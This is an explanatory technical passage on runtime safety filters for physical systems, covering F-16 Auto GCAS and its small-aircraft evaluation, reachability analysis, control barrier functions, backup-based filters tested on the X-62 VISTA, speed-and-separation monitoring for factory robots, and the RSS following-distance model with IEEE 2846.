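The Air Force Research Laboratory also states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes, but does not give the analysis behind the figure. The closest explanation comes from Lyons and colleagues, who write that the system "was designed to prevent up to 98% of historical incidents". That suggests engineers estimated how many past accidents the system would have prevented, but Lyons and colleagues do not list the accidents or the assumptions. The figure cannot be a simple count based only on the 34 accidents, since 33 out of 34 is 97% and 34 out of 34 is 100%. The 98% is best read as a design estimate about past accidents, not a success rate measured in service, and "up to" makes it an upper limit.

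Other air forces are adopting the system anyway. The F-35 received it in 2019. In 2026 the US Navy was preparing to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. Israel's defence ministry has signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to put a similar system on its F-16s, according to Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*. Lockheed Martin and the US government have also developed a companion system that avoids other aircraft.

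### The 2025 evaluation for small aircraft

Small private aircraft have far more fatal accidents than airliners, and no automatic system of this kind is available for them. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025), a University of Tulsa study for the FAA, evaluated a NASA version. It cites an estimate that ground collision avoidance could prevent up to 26% of fatal accidents in US private flying and save about 110 lives a year. The study tested protection and nuisance separately.

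The test of protection used 64,493 simulated flights of a Cessna 172, a common four-seat aircraft, over 2,500 square miles of southern California. Each flight started at a random place, speed, bank angle and heading. One autopilot flew the aircraft towards the ground, and a second flew the recovery when the system activated. The system activated 49,804 times and the aircraft still crashed in 771 of those cases, which gives a protection rate of 98.45%. This figure is unrelated to the F-16's 98%. Many of the crashes happened in steep mountains or close to the speed at which the wings stop producing enough lift.

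To measure how often the system would intervene unnecessarily, the evaluators reconstructed flights from position broadcasts by real Cessna 172s near Los Angeles between January and April 2021. The system would have intervened at least once in 34% of 8,241 flight segments, although none of the flights ended in a collision. It would have activated 6,757 times in 3,377 hours, or about twice an hour. The loosest limit that LeClair and colleagues propose is one nuisance activation in ten hours, for continuous low flying in mountains. Most of the activations in the test came near runways, often when pilots were practising landings.

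To reduce such nuisance activations, the system already included an option to suppress activations inside a rectangle around each known runway. When the evaluators ran the same March 2021 flights with and without suppression, 66% of flight segments had no activations with it, compared with 40% without it. Many of the remaining activations occurred just outside the rectangles. Enlarging the rectangles would remove more nuisance activations but leave a larger area unprotected.

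Both results have weaknesses. The nuisance test had to infer bank angles from position reports and ignored the wind, and a few of the activations were justified or came from faulty data. But the problem is too large for these errors to account for it. LeClair and colleagues report few nuisances in 53 test flights with another version of the software, but those flights totaled only 61 hours and also exposed critical deficiencies in it.

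The protection test was less demanding than real flying would be. The evaluators had tuned the system's prediction to match the simulated Cessna, and in every scenario the aircraft carried one 180-pound pilot and the same amount of fuel. In a separate set of 645 trials, they compared the predicted path with the simulated one under other conditions. The prediction was accurate in most trials, but it was worse for heavy or unevenly loaded aircraft and for turns in winds above 10 knots. In one left turn in a 30-knot wind, the aircraft's sideways deviation exceeded the evaluators' tolerance by 200 feet. Prediction errors also affected the protection test, where recoveries to the left failed 3.4% of the time and those to the right 1.2%. Hook and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to the tuning of the prediction.

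The paper concludes that this version leans towards high protection and high nuisance, and that its developers may have to give up some protection to reduce the nuisance. Most of the simulated recoveries cleared the ground by more than the 50-foot margin, so the system has some room to act later.

### Where the protection stops

The terrain map is also a model, and its makers err on the safe side by compressing the data so that the stored ground can be too high but not too low. In the California simulations, the map was typically about 15 feet above a more detailed one. Small errors in the map made little difference to the outcome, and the aircraft still recovered where the two maps disagreed most, by 150 feet.

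An obstacle missing from the map is more dangerous than a small error in ground height. A map of ground heights contains no masts, cranes or power lines unless someone adds them. If a 300-foot mast is missing, a 50-foot margin covers only the bottom 50 feet, and the monitor will treat a path through the rest as safe.

Navigation errors matter most in mountains, where a sideways error becomes an error in height. If an aircraft over a 30° slope is 50 m from its estimated position, the ground beneath it can be up to 29 m higher than expected. Searching a circle around each point compensates for this only if the circle is at least as large as the actual error. LeClair and colleagues therefore want the system to go into standby when its position, height or airspeed data become too inaccurate. This leaves the pilot without automatic protection, and the pilot may be in cloud with failing instruments.

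The system also has to stay off in some normal conditions. A landing aircraft is heading toward the ground, so designers suppress activations near runways or when the landing gear is down. As a result, the system may not intervene if a pilot descends into a hill with the gear down.

The model does not cover some other crashes, because its predicted recovery assumes a healthy aircraft. An F-16 that crashed in South Korea in 2023 had partially lost power (Cohen, 2024, *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea*). Another crashed in Michigan in September 2026 after a possible bird strike (Greet, 2026, *F-16 Crashes in Northern Michigan, Pilot in Stable Condition After Ejecting*). These accidents don't contradict a claim that there have been no crashes from controlled flight into terrain, but that claim is much narrower than saying there have been no crashes at all.

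### Do pilots trust it?

F-16 pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, so it protects them only if they are willing to leave it on. Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base. The pilots cared most that the system did not intervene without good reason. They also trusted it because they had seen it work repeatedly in tests and because it flew the recovery they had been trained to fly. Two arrows on the cockpit display move toward each other as a recovery approaches, so pilots can see an intervention coming.

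The study is consistent with the designers' decision to put avoiding nuisance activations ahead of protection, but it is small and has no comparison group. Test pilots who have watched hundreds of recoveries may also trust the system more than squadron pilots who have never seen one. One of the researchers, Mark Skoog of NASA, had worked on Auto GCAS.

Pilots can also trust the system too much. Lyons and colleagues warn that some might fly more aggressively because they expect a rescue, and that the arrows could help them by showing how close they are to the limit. They left it to later research to measure whether Auto GCAS changes how pilots fly. The estimates of lives saved assume that it does not. *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* (Walsh, 2026) reports a US safety committee's warning that, in private flying, overreliance on ordinary autopilots and declining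 hand-flying skills can contribute to fatal collisions with terrain.

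## How can a model keep a system within limits without taking over completely?

Auto GCAS takes over the aircraft completely, which suits an emergency lasting a few seconds. Full takeovers would make a bridge-inspection drone useless, because it constantly works close to concrete and would keep retreating. A less disruptive filter changes each command only as much as safety requires. To do this, it needs a measure of how far the system is from the edge of the safe set, not only a check that the system is still inside.

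### What makes a set of states safe?

The delivery robot's state consists of its gap to the box, p, and its speed, v. Ignore the reaction time for now. The limit is p ≥ 0, since the robot must not hit the box, but many states within this limit are already hopeless, because the robot is moving too fast to stop. As Kim notes in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026), a robot with maximum braking b can avoid the box only if

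p ≥ v²/(2b).

This is the braking distance from the earlier example, 1.0 m at 2 m/s on a dry floor.

A set of states is forward invariant under a particular controller if a system that starts in the set never leaves it. The set is control invariant if at least one controller, using only commands the machine can carry out, makes it forward invariant. The set p ≥ v²/(2b) is forward invariant under full braking, so it is control invariant, even though it is not forward invariant under a controller that holds a steady 2 m/s. The larger set p ≥ 0 is not control invariant, because it includes states from which no controller can keep the system inside.

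The safe set is the largest control invariant set within the limits. It depends on what the machine can do as well as on the limits, so a wet floor shrinks it even though the limits stay the same.

### Working backwards from harm

The robot's safe set can be written in one line using simple physics, but for a machine that turns, climbs and drifts in the wind, engineers usually have to compute the set numerically. The standard method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, works backwards from the harmful states.

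Let l(x) be the margin to harm in state x, such as the gap to the box, and let f(x,u) be the next state if the system applies command u. Then let V(x) be the smallest margin the system will ever have from now on if it always chooses the best command. *CrossSafe* (2026) gives the rule that V must satisfy:

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of V(f(x,u)) }.

The worst margin from now on, V, is the smaller of the present margin and the worst margin after the best available command. The safe set contains every state where V is at least zero.

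V appears on both sides of the rule, so a computer starts with V = l and applies the rule repeatedly until V stops changing. Suppose the robot chooses a command every half second, can slow by up to 1 m/s in that time and cannot reverse. It travels 0.75 m while slowing from 2 to 1 m/s, and another 0.25 m while slowing from 1 m/s to a stop.

| Round | V at 1 m/s | V at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Start | p | p |
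| 1 | p − 0.25 m | p − 0.75 m |
| 2 | p − 0.25 m | p − 1.0 m |
| 3 | no change | no change |

At 2 m/s, the robot is safe if p is at least 1.0 m, which agrees with the braking formula. The computer found this without being given the formula. It can do the same for an aircraft, and it can assume the worst possible wind or opponent actions within stated bounds.

The drawback is that the computer has to store V for every combination of values of the state variables. With 100 values for each variable, two variables need 10,000 entries, four need 100 million and eight need 10 quadrillion. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts the practical limit at roughly five or six variables and reports that even small problems usually take seconds to minutes.

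Faster hardware has made small problems much quicker to solve. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) describes a program for graphics processors that solves a three-variable problem 112 times a second and a four-variable one 61 times a second. A robot can therefore recompute its safe set while moving, for example when the wind changes, instead of relying on a table computed before the mission. But the four-variable grid has only 31 values per variable, or about 920,000 cells. An equally fine eight-variable grid would have about 850 billion cells, and at the same time per cell, one solution would take about four hours instead of 16 milliseconds.

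Once V is available, the simplest filter lets every command through while V is positive and applies the best command when V reaches zero. In theory this is the least restrictive filter possible, but in practice V can fall below zero between two control updates. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) measured the effect in simulation, with a small robot driving at 0.3 m/s among four round obstacles. The main controller ignored the obstacles, while the filter had perfect measurements and an exact model of the robot's motion. With updates every 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, only 5 to 11 of every 100 runs were free of collisions.

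Borquez then made the filter act in any state from which the robot could cross the edge before the next update. This raised the number of safe runs to between 67 and 86 out of 100. The remaining runs failed because the calculation of V still assumed that the filter could adjust its commands continuously. The coarse grid may also have contributed to the collisions, since its spacing was 20 mm and the median collision depth with the original filter was only 16 to 46 mm.

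### Limiting how fast the margin can shrink

A control barrier function avoids the huge table. Designers choose a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and the filter enforces one condition on how fast h changes:

dh/dt ≥ −α·h.

The margin h can shrink no faster than α times its current value. If it shrinks at that maximum rate, it follows h(0)·e^(−αt), which approaches zero without reaching it. The condition hardly restricts the system far from the edge, but at the edge, where h = 0, it prevents the margin from shrinking at all.

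In each control cycle, the filter chooses the permitted command closest to the main controller's command. In symbols, it chooses u to minimise (u − u_main)² subject to the condition on h. Engineers call this a quadratic program. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact solution for actuators without limits. If the main controller's command already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter shifts it in the direction that increases h fastest, by just enough to satisfy the condition.

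Suppose the filter sets the robot's speed directly and h is the gap p. The gap shrinks at the robot's speed, so the condition becomes v ≤ α·p. With α = 1 per second, a command of 2 m/s passes unchanged until the gap narrows to 2 m. At 1.5 m the filter reduces it to 1.5 m/s, and at 0.5 m to 0.5 m/s. The robot slows down smoothly while the main controller keeps steering.

This example ignores the limits of the brakes. To keep its speed at α·p, the robot has to brake at α·v, or 2α m/s² at 2 m/s.

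| α (per second) | Gap at which slowing starts | Braking required at first | Result with brakes of 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 m | 1 m/s² | Stays clear, even on the wet floor |
| 1 | 2 m | 2 m/s² | Stays clear, using all its braking |
| 4 | 0.5 m | 8 m/s² | Hits the box at about 1.4 m/s |

A large α interferes less but relies on late, hard braking. A small α is easier to satisfy but slows the robot much earlier than necessary, since full braking from 2 m/s takes only 1.0 m.

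Kim distinguishes a candidate barrier function, which only describes the limits, from a valid one, for which every state within the limits has a command that keeps the system within them. Kim argues that without a proof of validity, the claimed guarantee is only that the system is safe if a safe controller exists.

In Kim's simulations, a robot with a maximum acceleration of 5 m/s² crossed a square area containing ten obstacles, with 100 trials for each setting. A crude filter that checked only the position two time steps ahead allowed collisions in 87% to 93% of trials. A barrier filter adapted for inertia allowed none when its two gains, which play the role of α, were 1 or 2. With both gains at 5, it allowed collisions in 50% to 82% of trials, depending on the top speed. Kim notes that the collision-free settings are still unproven.

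When Kim simulated machines that can stop instantly, even the crude filter had no collisions, so demonstrations on such machines are poor evidence that a filter will work on a car or an aircraft.

### Planning a way out in every cycle

A predictive safety filter plans several steps ahead. In each cycle, it searches for command sequences that keep the system's predicted path within the limits and end in a set of states already known to be safe. It picks a sequence whose first command is as close as possible to the one the main controller proposed. The system carries out that command, and the filter searches again using new measurements. If a later search fails, the system can follow the rest of the last successful plan.

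This avoids the heavy advance computation that reachability requires, as *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (2025) points out. But the search has to finish within the control cycle, and the prediction has to stay accurate over the whole plan.

| Method | Computing cost | Conservatism | What designers must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Grows exponentially with the number of variables, but looking up the result is quick | Lowest the model allows, apart from grid and timing errors | How the system moves, its command limits and the worst disturbance |
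| Control barrier function | One small optimisation per cycle | Depends on h and α, and can be high | How the system moves, and an h that works within the actuator limits |
| Predictive safety filter | A larger optimisation per cycle | Falls with longer plans and a larger final safe set | How the system moves over the whole plan, and a final safe set |

The methods can also be combined. According to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, the result of a reachability analysis can serve as a barrier function or as the final safe set of a predictive filter. This solves the hardest part of designing either one, but only for systems small enough for reachability analysis.

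### Simulating the fallback manoeuvre

Backup-based filters are an option for larger systems. They do not look for every safe state, only for those from which one particular fallback manoeuvre works. Designers start with a small set in which the fallback can hold the system indefinitely. For the delivery robot, this could be every state in which it stands still clear of the box. In each cycle, the filter then does the following:

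1. It simulates the fallback manoeuvre from the current state for a fixed time T.
2. It calculates the margin to every limit along the simulated path and keeps the smallest.
3. It calculates how far inside the known safe set the path ends.
4. It takes the smaller of these two numbers as h. If h is at least zero, the current state is safe.

The states that pass this test form a control invariant set. If the fallback works from the current state, it still works a moment after the system starts following it, because the system is further along the same path. The path ends in the known set, where the fallback keeps the system. The simulated fallback uses only commands that the actuators can deliver, so designers do not need a separate proof that the brakes or control surfaces are strong enough.

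The test also takes little computation. For an aircraft with eight variables, it needs one simulation of eight equations instead of a table with billions of entries.

Because h also measures how much margin is left, a filter can adjust how strongly it intervenes instead of switching completely. It can blend the two commands, or use h as a barrier function and solve for the nearest safe command.

As with any monitor that judges safety by the fallback, the drawback is extra caution. Kim and colleagues compared ways to reduce it in a simulated corridor, where an obstacle as wide as the corridor passed repeatedly at 3 m/s. The robot could reach only 1.5 m/s, and its fallback was to hide in a pocket at the side. Two filters tested whether the robot could retreat immediately or almost immediately. They kept sending it back to the pocket, and it never reached its goal. They left the main controller's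 command unchanged 28.8% and 55.3% of the time.

A third filter, gatekeeper, searched for the longest time the main controller could continue and still leave a workable retreat. Its robot hid once, then drove to the goal, with the main controller in charge 87.5% of the time. A parallel version of the search took 1.3 milliseconds on average. These results come from only five trials per method, but they show that some of the caution comes from when the filter tests the fallback, not from the fallback itself.

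### Flight tests on an F-16

The fullest test of gradual intervention on a large aircraft used the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 that Lockheed Martin modified for testing experimental flight software. The test took place at Edwards Air Force Base between 9 and 20 September 2024. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (March 2026), Singletary, Cohen and colleagues report 14 test points in five flights, which they believe were the first flights of a barrier-function filter on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

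Their filter, Guardrails, predicts the aircraft's motion with eight variables: roll, pitch and heading angles, north and east position, altitude, roll rate, and load factor (the force the pilot feels, measured in g). The filter controls the commanded roll rate and load factor. The model treats the aircraft as a point that always flies in the direction its nose is pointing, and it leaves out wind and changes in airspeed. It also assumes that roll rate and load factor approach their commanded values smoothly, without overshooting.

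The fallback is a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction is shorter. At bank angle φ and speed V, the turn has a radius of V²/(g·tan φ) and a load factor of 1/cos φ. At 200 m/s and a 60-degree bank, the radius is about 2.4 km and the load is 2 g.

Guardrails then blends the pilot's command with the fallback command:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × fallback, with λ = exp(−β·max(0, h)).

Here h comes from the simulated fallback, and β sets how close to the edge the aircraft has to be before the filter acts strongly. The table shows λ for different values of β·h. In the last column, the pilot commands a roll of 30 degrees per second towards a boundary and the fallback commands 10 degrees per second away from it.

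| β·h | λ | Resulting roll command |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.007 | 29.7°/s towards the boundary |
| 2 | 0.135 | 24.6°/s towards |
| 1 | 0.368 | 15.3°/s towards |
| 0.5 | 0.607 | 5.7°/s towards |
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 6.2°/s away |
| 0 | 1 | 10°/s away |

At the edge of the set, λ is 1 and the fallback has full control, so the system cannot leave the set as long as the model is right. Doubling β halves the margin at which λ reaches any given value.

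The pilots deliberately attacked the limits, alone and in combination. One limit was a geofence, an invisible wall that the aircraft must not cross.

| Limits | What the pilot did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Load between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | Commands stayed within the limits, but the measured load overshot by fractions of a g |
| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then descend through the floor | Both limits held, but the aircraft oscillated near them |
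| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned parallel to the fence and stayed outside |
| Geofence and altitude floor | Descended towards both at once | The aircraft banked to about 60 degrees and raised its nose, and both limits held |
| Geofence, floor and load | Attacked repeatedly, for ten minutes in one test | The fence and floor held, with slight load overshoots |

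Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes. In the altitude test, λ always stayed below 1, so the pilot kept some control even while pushing against the limits. When the pilot flew away from a limit, λ fell quickly and the filter stopped intervening. But while the pilot was rolling towards the geofence, λ was close to 1, so the filter had taken over almost completely. Gradual intervention avoids a sudden switch, but a pilot who keeps pushing towards a boundary can still lose nearly all control.

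The load overshoots came from a mismatch between the model and the real aircraft. Guardrails enforced the g-limits by capping the command. This is enough in the model, where the load approaches the command from one side and never passes it. The real chain from command to control surfaces is more complicated, and the measured load briefly exceeded the cap. Singletary and colleagues suggest setting the cap slightly inside the true limit or using a more detailed actuator model.

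The oscillation came from the blending rule. As the pilot flew towards the altitude floor, λ rose and the fallback pushed the aircraft back up. This increased the margin, so λ fell and the pilot's command took effect again. A smaller β, which gives the fallback more control near the limit, would damp the motion, and so would a stronger fallback. The designers chose neither because they wanted the pilot to keep enough control near the limit.

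Van Wijk and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the flight tests, propose a different repair. Their filter calculates the smallest λ that satisfies the barrier condition along the simulated fallback, instead of reading λ off a fixed curve. In simulations of an aircraft modelled with eight variables and flying toward a geofence, this removed the oscillation that the fixed curve produced. The method requires solving 24 equations, compared with 72 for a full backup barrier function. However, the filter can choose only mixtures of the pilot's command and the fallback, even if some other command would be better.

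The guardrails also activated relatively far from the altitude floor, which restricted the pilot more than necessary. Singletary and colleagues think a better fallback or a retuned blending curve would reduce this. They also report rapid losses of speed in some tests, which the model could not predict because it treats airspeed as fixed. They suggest limiting pitch and the angle between the wings and the airflow.

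The tests are strong evidence that the filter can run on a real fighter and resist a hostile pilot, but weak evidence of how often it fails. All 14 succeeded, which by the formula used earlier for clean driving records shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 19%. Even that limit assumes the tests were independent and alike. Singletary heads 3Laws, a company that develops such filters for commercial use.

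Leaving wind out of the simulation could matter near a geofence. At 200 m/s and a 60-degree bank, an aircraft heading straight at the fence takes about 18 seconds to turn parallel to it. In that time, a 20 m/s wind towards the fence would carry the aircraft about 370 m closer than the simulation predicts. New measurements in every cycle would reveal part of that drift, but the filter would still begin the turn with too little room.

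### Safe but stuck

A filter can enforce every limit and still stop the system from doing its job. Suppose a robot's main controller steers it straight at a target behind a round pillar, and the filter removes the part of the command that leads into the pillar. If the robot approaches exactly head-on, that part is the whole command, so the robot stops in front of the pillar and never reaches the target.

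*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows when such unwanted resting points occur. They lie on the edge of the safe set, where the filter's correction cancels the motion the main controller would cause. Changing α does not remove them. Under the paper's assumptions, a system with two state variables and a bounded unsafe region, such as a pillar, has an odd number of these points, and therefore at least one.

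If there is only one resting point, it is unstable, so a small nudge sends the robot round one side of the pillar. If there are three, one is stable and draws the robot in from the surrounding area, and a nudge may not free it. Mestres and colleagues also found filtered systems that circle endlessly or drift away without limit, although the main controller alone would have brought them to their target.

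Several groups have since looked for tests that designers can run in advance. Mestres and Mousavi (2026), in *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems*, give conditions under which a filtered linear system gets stuck, diverges or reliably reaches its target. In a linear system, effects are proportional to their causes. *Stability Analysis in Multi-Constraint Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) extends the analysis to several limits at once, and *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems* (2026) studies which starting points still lead to the target in systems with two variables. Real aircraft and cars are not linear, so these tests cover only simplified versions of them.

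Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, propose a repair in which a computer tunes the main controller and the filter together. In their numerical examples, this removed stable resting points while the system stayed in the safe set. But joint tuning gives up part of the appeal of the Simplex architecture, which lets developers change the main controller without touching the monitor. If developers replace a jointly tuned main controller, the proof of safety still holds, but they lose the evidence that the robot will reach its target.

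A filter can also hold its limit perfectly while parts of the state that h leaves out grow without bound, as *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) shows. For example, a filter could keep a cart on its track while the pole balanced on top of the cart falls over. Designers therefore have to examine the whole machine, and Choi and colleagues propose conditions for checking that the rest of the system can remain stable while the filter pushes h in only one direction.

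### When no safe command exists

The nearest safe command is useful only if the machine can carry it out. An aircraft's control surfaces can move only so far and so fast, and a filter that ignores these limits may calculate a correction the aircraft cannot make. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) includes both limits in the optimisation. Its method finds the best command in a fixed number of steps, so designers know how long the calculation will take, and it checks whether any suitable command exists.

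When a filter finds that no available command satisfies its safety condition, *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) advises engineers to check whether the machine could stay within the chosen set at all before they adjust α. If the set includes states from which even maximum braking cannot keep the machine inside it, no setting of α will help, and the designers need a smaller set. Adjusting α may not help even when the actuators are unlimited. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) proves that, for one common class of barrier functions in linear systems, if the condition is impossible to satisfy somewhere in the set, raising α cannot fix it.

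Limits can also conflict, even when the system could satisfy each one alone. A robot between two approaching people may have a safe response to either one but not to both. Kim simulated a robot among 20 moving obstacles, with 500 trials for each version of the controller. The robot collided in 19.4% of trials with the main controller alone and in 10.8% with a barrier filter added. Kim attributes the remaining collisions to conflicts between limits, calculation errors and the intervals between commands. Backup-based filters avoid such conflicts by checking one fallback against all the limits together, but in a crowd the result depends on the model's predictions of how everyone else will move.

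## What should the model assume that people and other vehicles will do?

Designers cannot measure what a stranger will do in the next two seconds the way they can measure how hard a robot brakes, so the model has to assume something. If it literally assumed the worst, driving would be impossible. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car on a busy motorway with vehicles on every side. Nothing the car does can guarantee that none of them will hit it.

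Designers therefore assume the worst behaviour within stated bounds. For example, they assume that a person may walk towards the robot at up to 1.6 m/s, and that the car ahead may brake without warning at up to 8 m/s². The monitor protects against any behaviour within these bounds, but not beyond them. Wider bounds cover more of what people do, but make the machine slower and sometimes useless.

### Stopping a robot before a person reaches it

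Factories use the simplest version. A robot arm that works without a fence has to stop before anyone can walk into it, a method called speed and separation monitoring. The rules first appeared in a 2016 specification, ISO/TS 15066, and are now part of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. The distance between person and robot must never fall below

S_p = v_h·(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

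The first term is how far the person walks, at speed v_h, while the robot reacts (T_r) and stops (T_s). The next two are how far the robot moves at speed v_r while reacting, and how far it moves while stopping. C is how far a hand can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and the two Z terms cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If nothing measures the person's speed, the formula uses 1.6 m/s for v_h, according to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021).

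A robot arm that moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and slows at 5 m/s² travels 0.1 m while reacting and another 0.1 m during the 0.2 s it takes to stop. In those 0.3 s, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.48 m. Adding 0.2 m for the three sensing terms brings the required distance to 0.88 m, more than half of which is due to the person's walking.

The robot does not have to stop as soon as someone comes closer than that, because a slower robot needs less room. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) uses the rule in reverse, as a speed limit that depends on the current distance S. If C now stands for all the sensing terms and a for the robot's braking, solving for the robot's speed gives

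v_max = √(v_h² + (a·T_r)² + 2a·(S − C)) − a·T_r − v_h.

| Distance to the person | Highest speed towards the person |
|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 2.5 m/s |
| 0.88 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.36 m | 0 |

Many factories use a coarser version with three zones, described in *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021). The robot moves at full speed in the green zone, slows down in the yellow and stops in the red.

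Published distances vary widely. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) gives about 0.8 m for a small arm moving at 0.5 m/s. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* gives only 0.236 m for a larger arm moving at 5 m/s, before adding the reach of a hand and the error in the person's position. That example assumes the arm stops in 0.1 s and 0.05 m. An arm that slowed steadily from 5 m/s in 0.1 s would travel 0.25 m, so the required distance would be 0.44 m. The formula is correct, but 0.236 m would be too short for a real robot that needs more time or distance to stop than the example assumes.

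The assumption about people is also easy to break. A person jogging at 4 m/s towards the first robot would need 1.6 m of clearance, so if the monitor triggered a stop only at 0.88 m, the arm would still be moving when the person reached it. A factory can forbid running or use the standard's other method, which allows contact as long as the robot moves too slowly to transfer a harmful amount of energy, but neither option is much use for a car travelling at 70 km/h.

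### A following distance for cars

Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, took their answer from the law. A driver's duty of care requires guarding against reasonable mistakes by others, but not against everything physically possible. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns this duty into formulas, starting from five rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on your right of way, be careful where you cannot see far, and avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another.

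The first rule gives the following distance. Suppose the car ahead, at speed v_f, suddenly brakes as hard as b_max. The car behind, at speed v_r, takes a time ρ to respond, and in the worst case it is accelerating at a during that time. It then brakes at b_min or more. The gap must be at least

d_min = max{0, v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)}.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers while it responds, and the third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. The last term is the braking distance of the car in front, which reduces the required gap because that car keeps moving forward while it brakes.

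If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the rear car covers 10.4 m while responding and 57.8 m while braking. The front car covers 25 m while braking, so the gap must be at least about 43 m.

If the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must make what RSS calls a proper response. It may accelerate at no more than a during the response time, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. In Simplex terms, the distance formula is the monitor and the proper response is the fallback. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always responds properly never hits the car in front, provided the front car brakes no harder than b_max and does not reverse. Other rules cover oncoming traffic, where both cars must brake. If there is a crash, the driver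 who failed to respond properly is responsible.

The definitions also keep the computation small. The car works out its proper response to each neighbour separately and applies the strictest limit on its acceleration. This works only because no rule requires a car to speed up. If RSS also required cars to accelerate away from a vehicle approaching fast from behind, a car between two others could face contradictory requirements.

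Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, points out that RSS is more a way of breaking safety down into checkable conditions than a way of driving. Other engineers can therefore reuse them. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses RSS as a case study in formal verification. Forrai, Neelgundmath and colleagues, in *Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles*, use its distance formula in a monitor that triggers an emergency stop.

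### How much depends on the parameters

The proof holds for any values of the four parameters as long as b_max is larger than b_min, but the following distance varies greatly with them. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Gap needed at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| As above | 43 m |
| The rear car always brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 24 m |
| The rear car does not accelerate while responding | 35 m |
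| The car ahead may brake at up to 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| The response takes 1 s | 63 m |
| The car ahead could stop instantly | 68 m |

A lane at this speed could carry about 1,500 cars an hour if every car kept a gap of 43 m, and about 2,500 if the gap were 24 m. A manufacturer therefore has a strong commercial reason to assume good brakes.

Suppose b_min is set to 6 m/s², but on a wet day the car can brake at only 4 m/s². The car follows at 24 m, as the formula permits. The car in front brakes at 8 m/s² and stops. The rear car does everything RSS requires and still hits the stationary car at about 12 m/s, or 45 km/h, which is fast enough to kill someone. As with the delivery robot on the wet floor, the model assumes stronger braking than the surface allows.

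The response time is just as easy to underestimate. Forrai and colleagues measured a delay of 0.3 s between an acceleration command and the start of their test vehicle's reaction, and a further lag as the acceleration built up. If the response time ρ is 0.5 s, these delays leave less than 0.2 s to see the danger and decide to brake. They compensate for the delay in the controller and leave it out of the later analysis, but no controller can make the brakes act before the command arrives.

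Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the rear car cannot know how hard the car in front can brake. A high b_max covers more cars but makes driving extremely defensive, and with an infinite b_max, every moving car counts as parked. They conclude that regulators should set the values, and that the values could differ for robotic cars, wet roads and snow.

### What IEEE 2846 settles

The engineering association IEEE took up part of that task in its standard 2846, published in April 2022. According to slides from IEEE (2022), the standard lists which properties of other road users a safety model must bound in each of several common situations, such as following a car, passing a cyclist or approaching a junction with a blocked view. For a car ahead, the only listed property is its maximum deceleration. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the listed properties include speed, how fast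 the person can change direction and how long they take to respond.

The standard requires bounds on behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", which it defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". It does not give the numbers, so a developer who uses b_max = 8 and one who uses b_max = 10 can both comply. In early 2022, IEEE knew of only two such figures in regulations. Germany allowed developers to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², and the UN's lane-keeping rule treated any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

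The standard also does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system, according to the working group's page, IEEE's *WG*. In a later recommended practice, 3321, IEEE (2024) gives guidance on choosing and validating values. IEEE has therefore specified which assumptions developers must make and described how to justify them, but developers still have to find the values.

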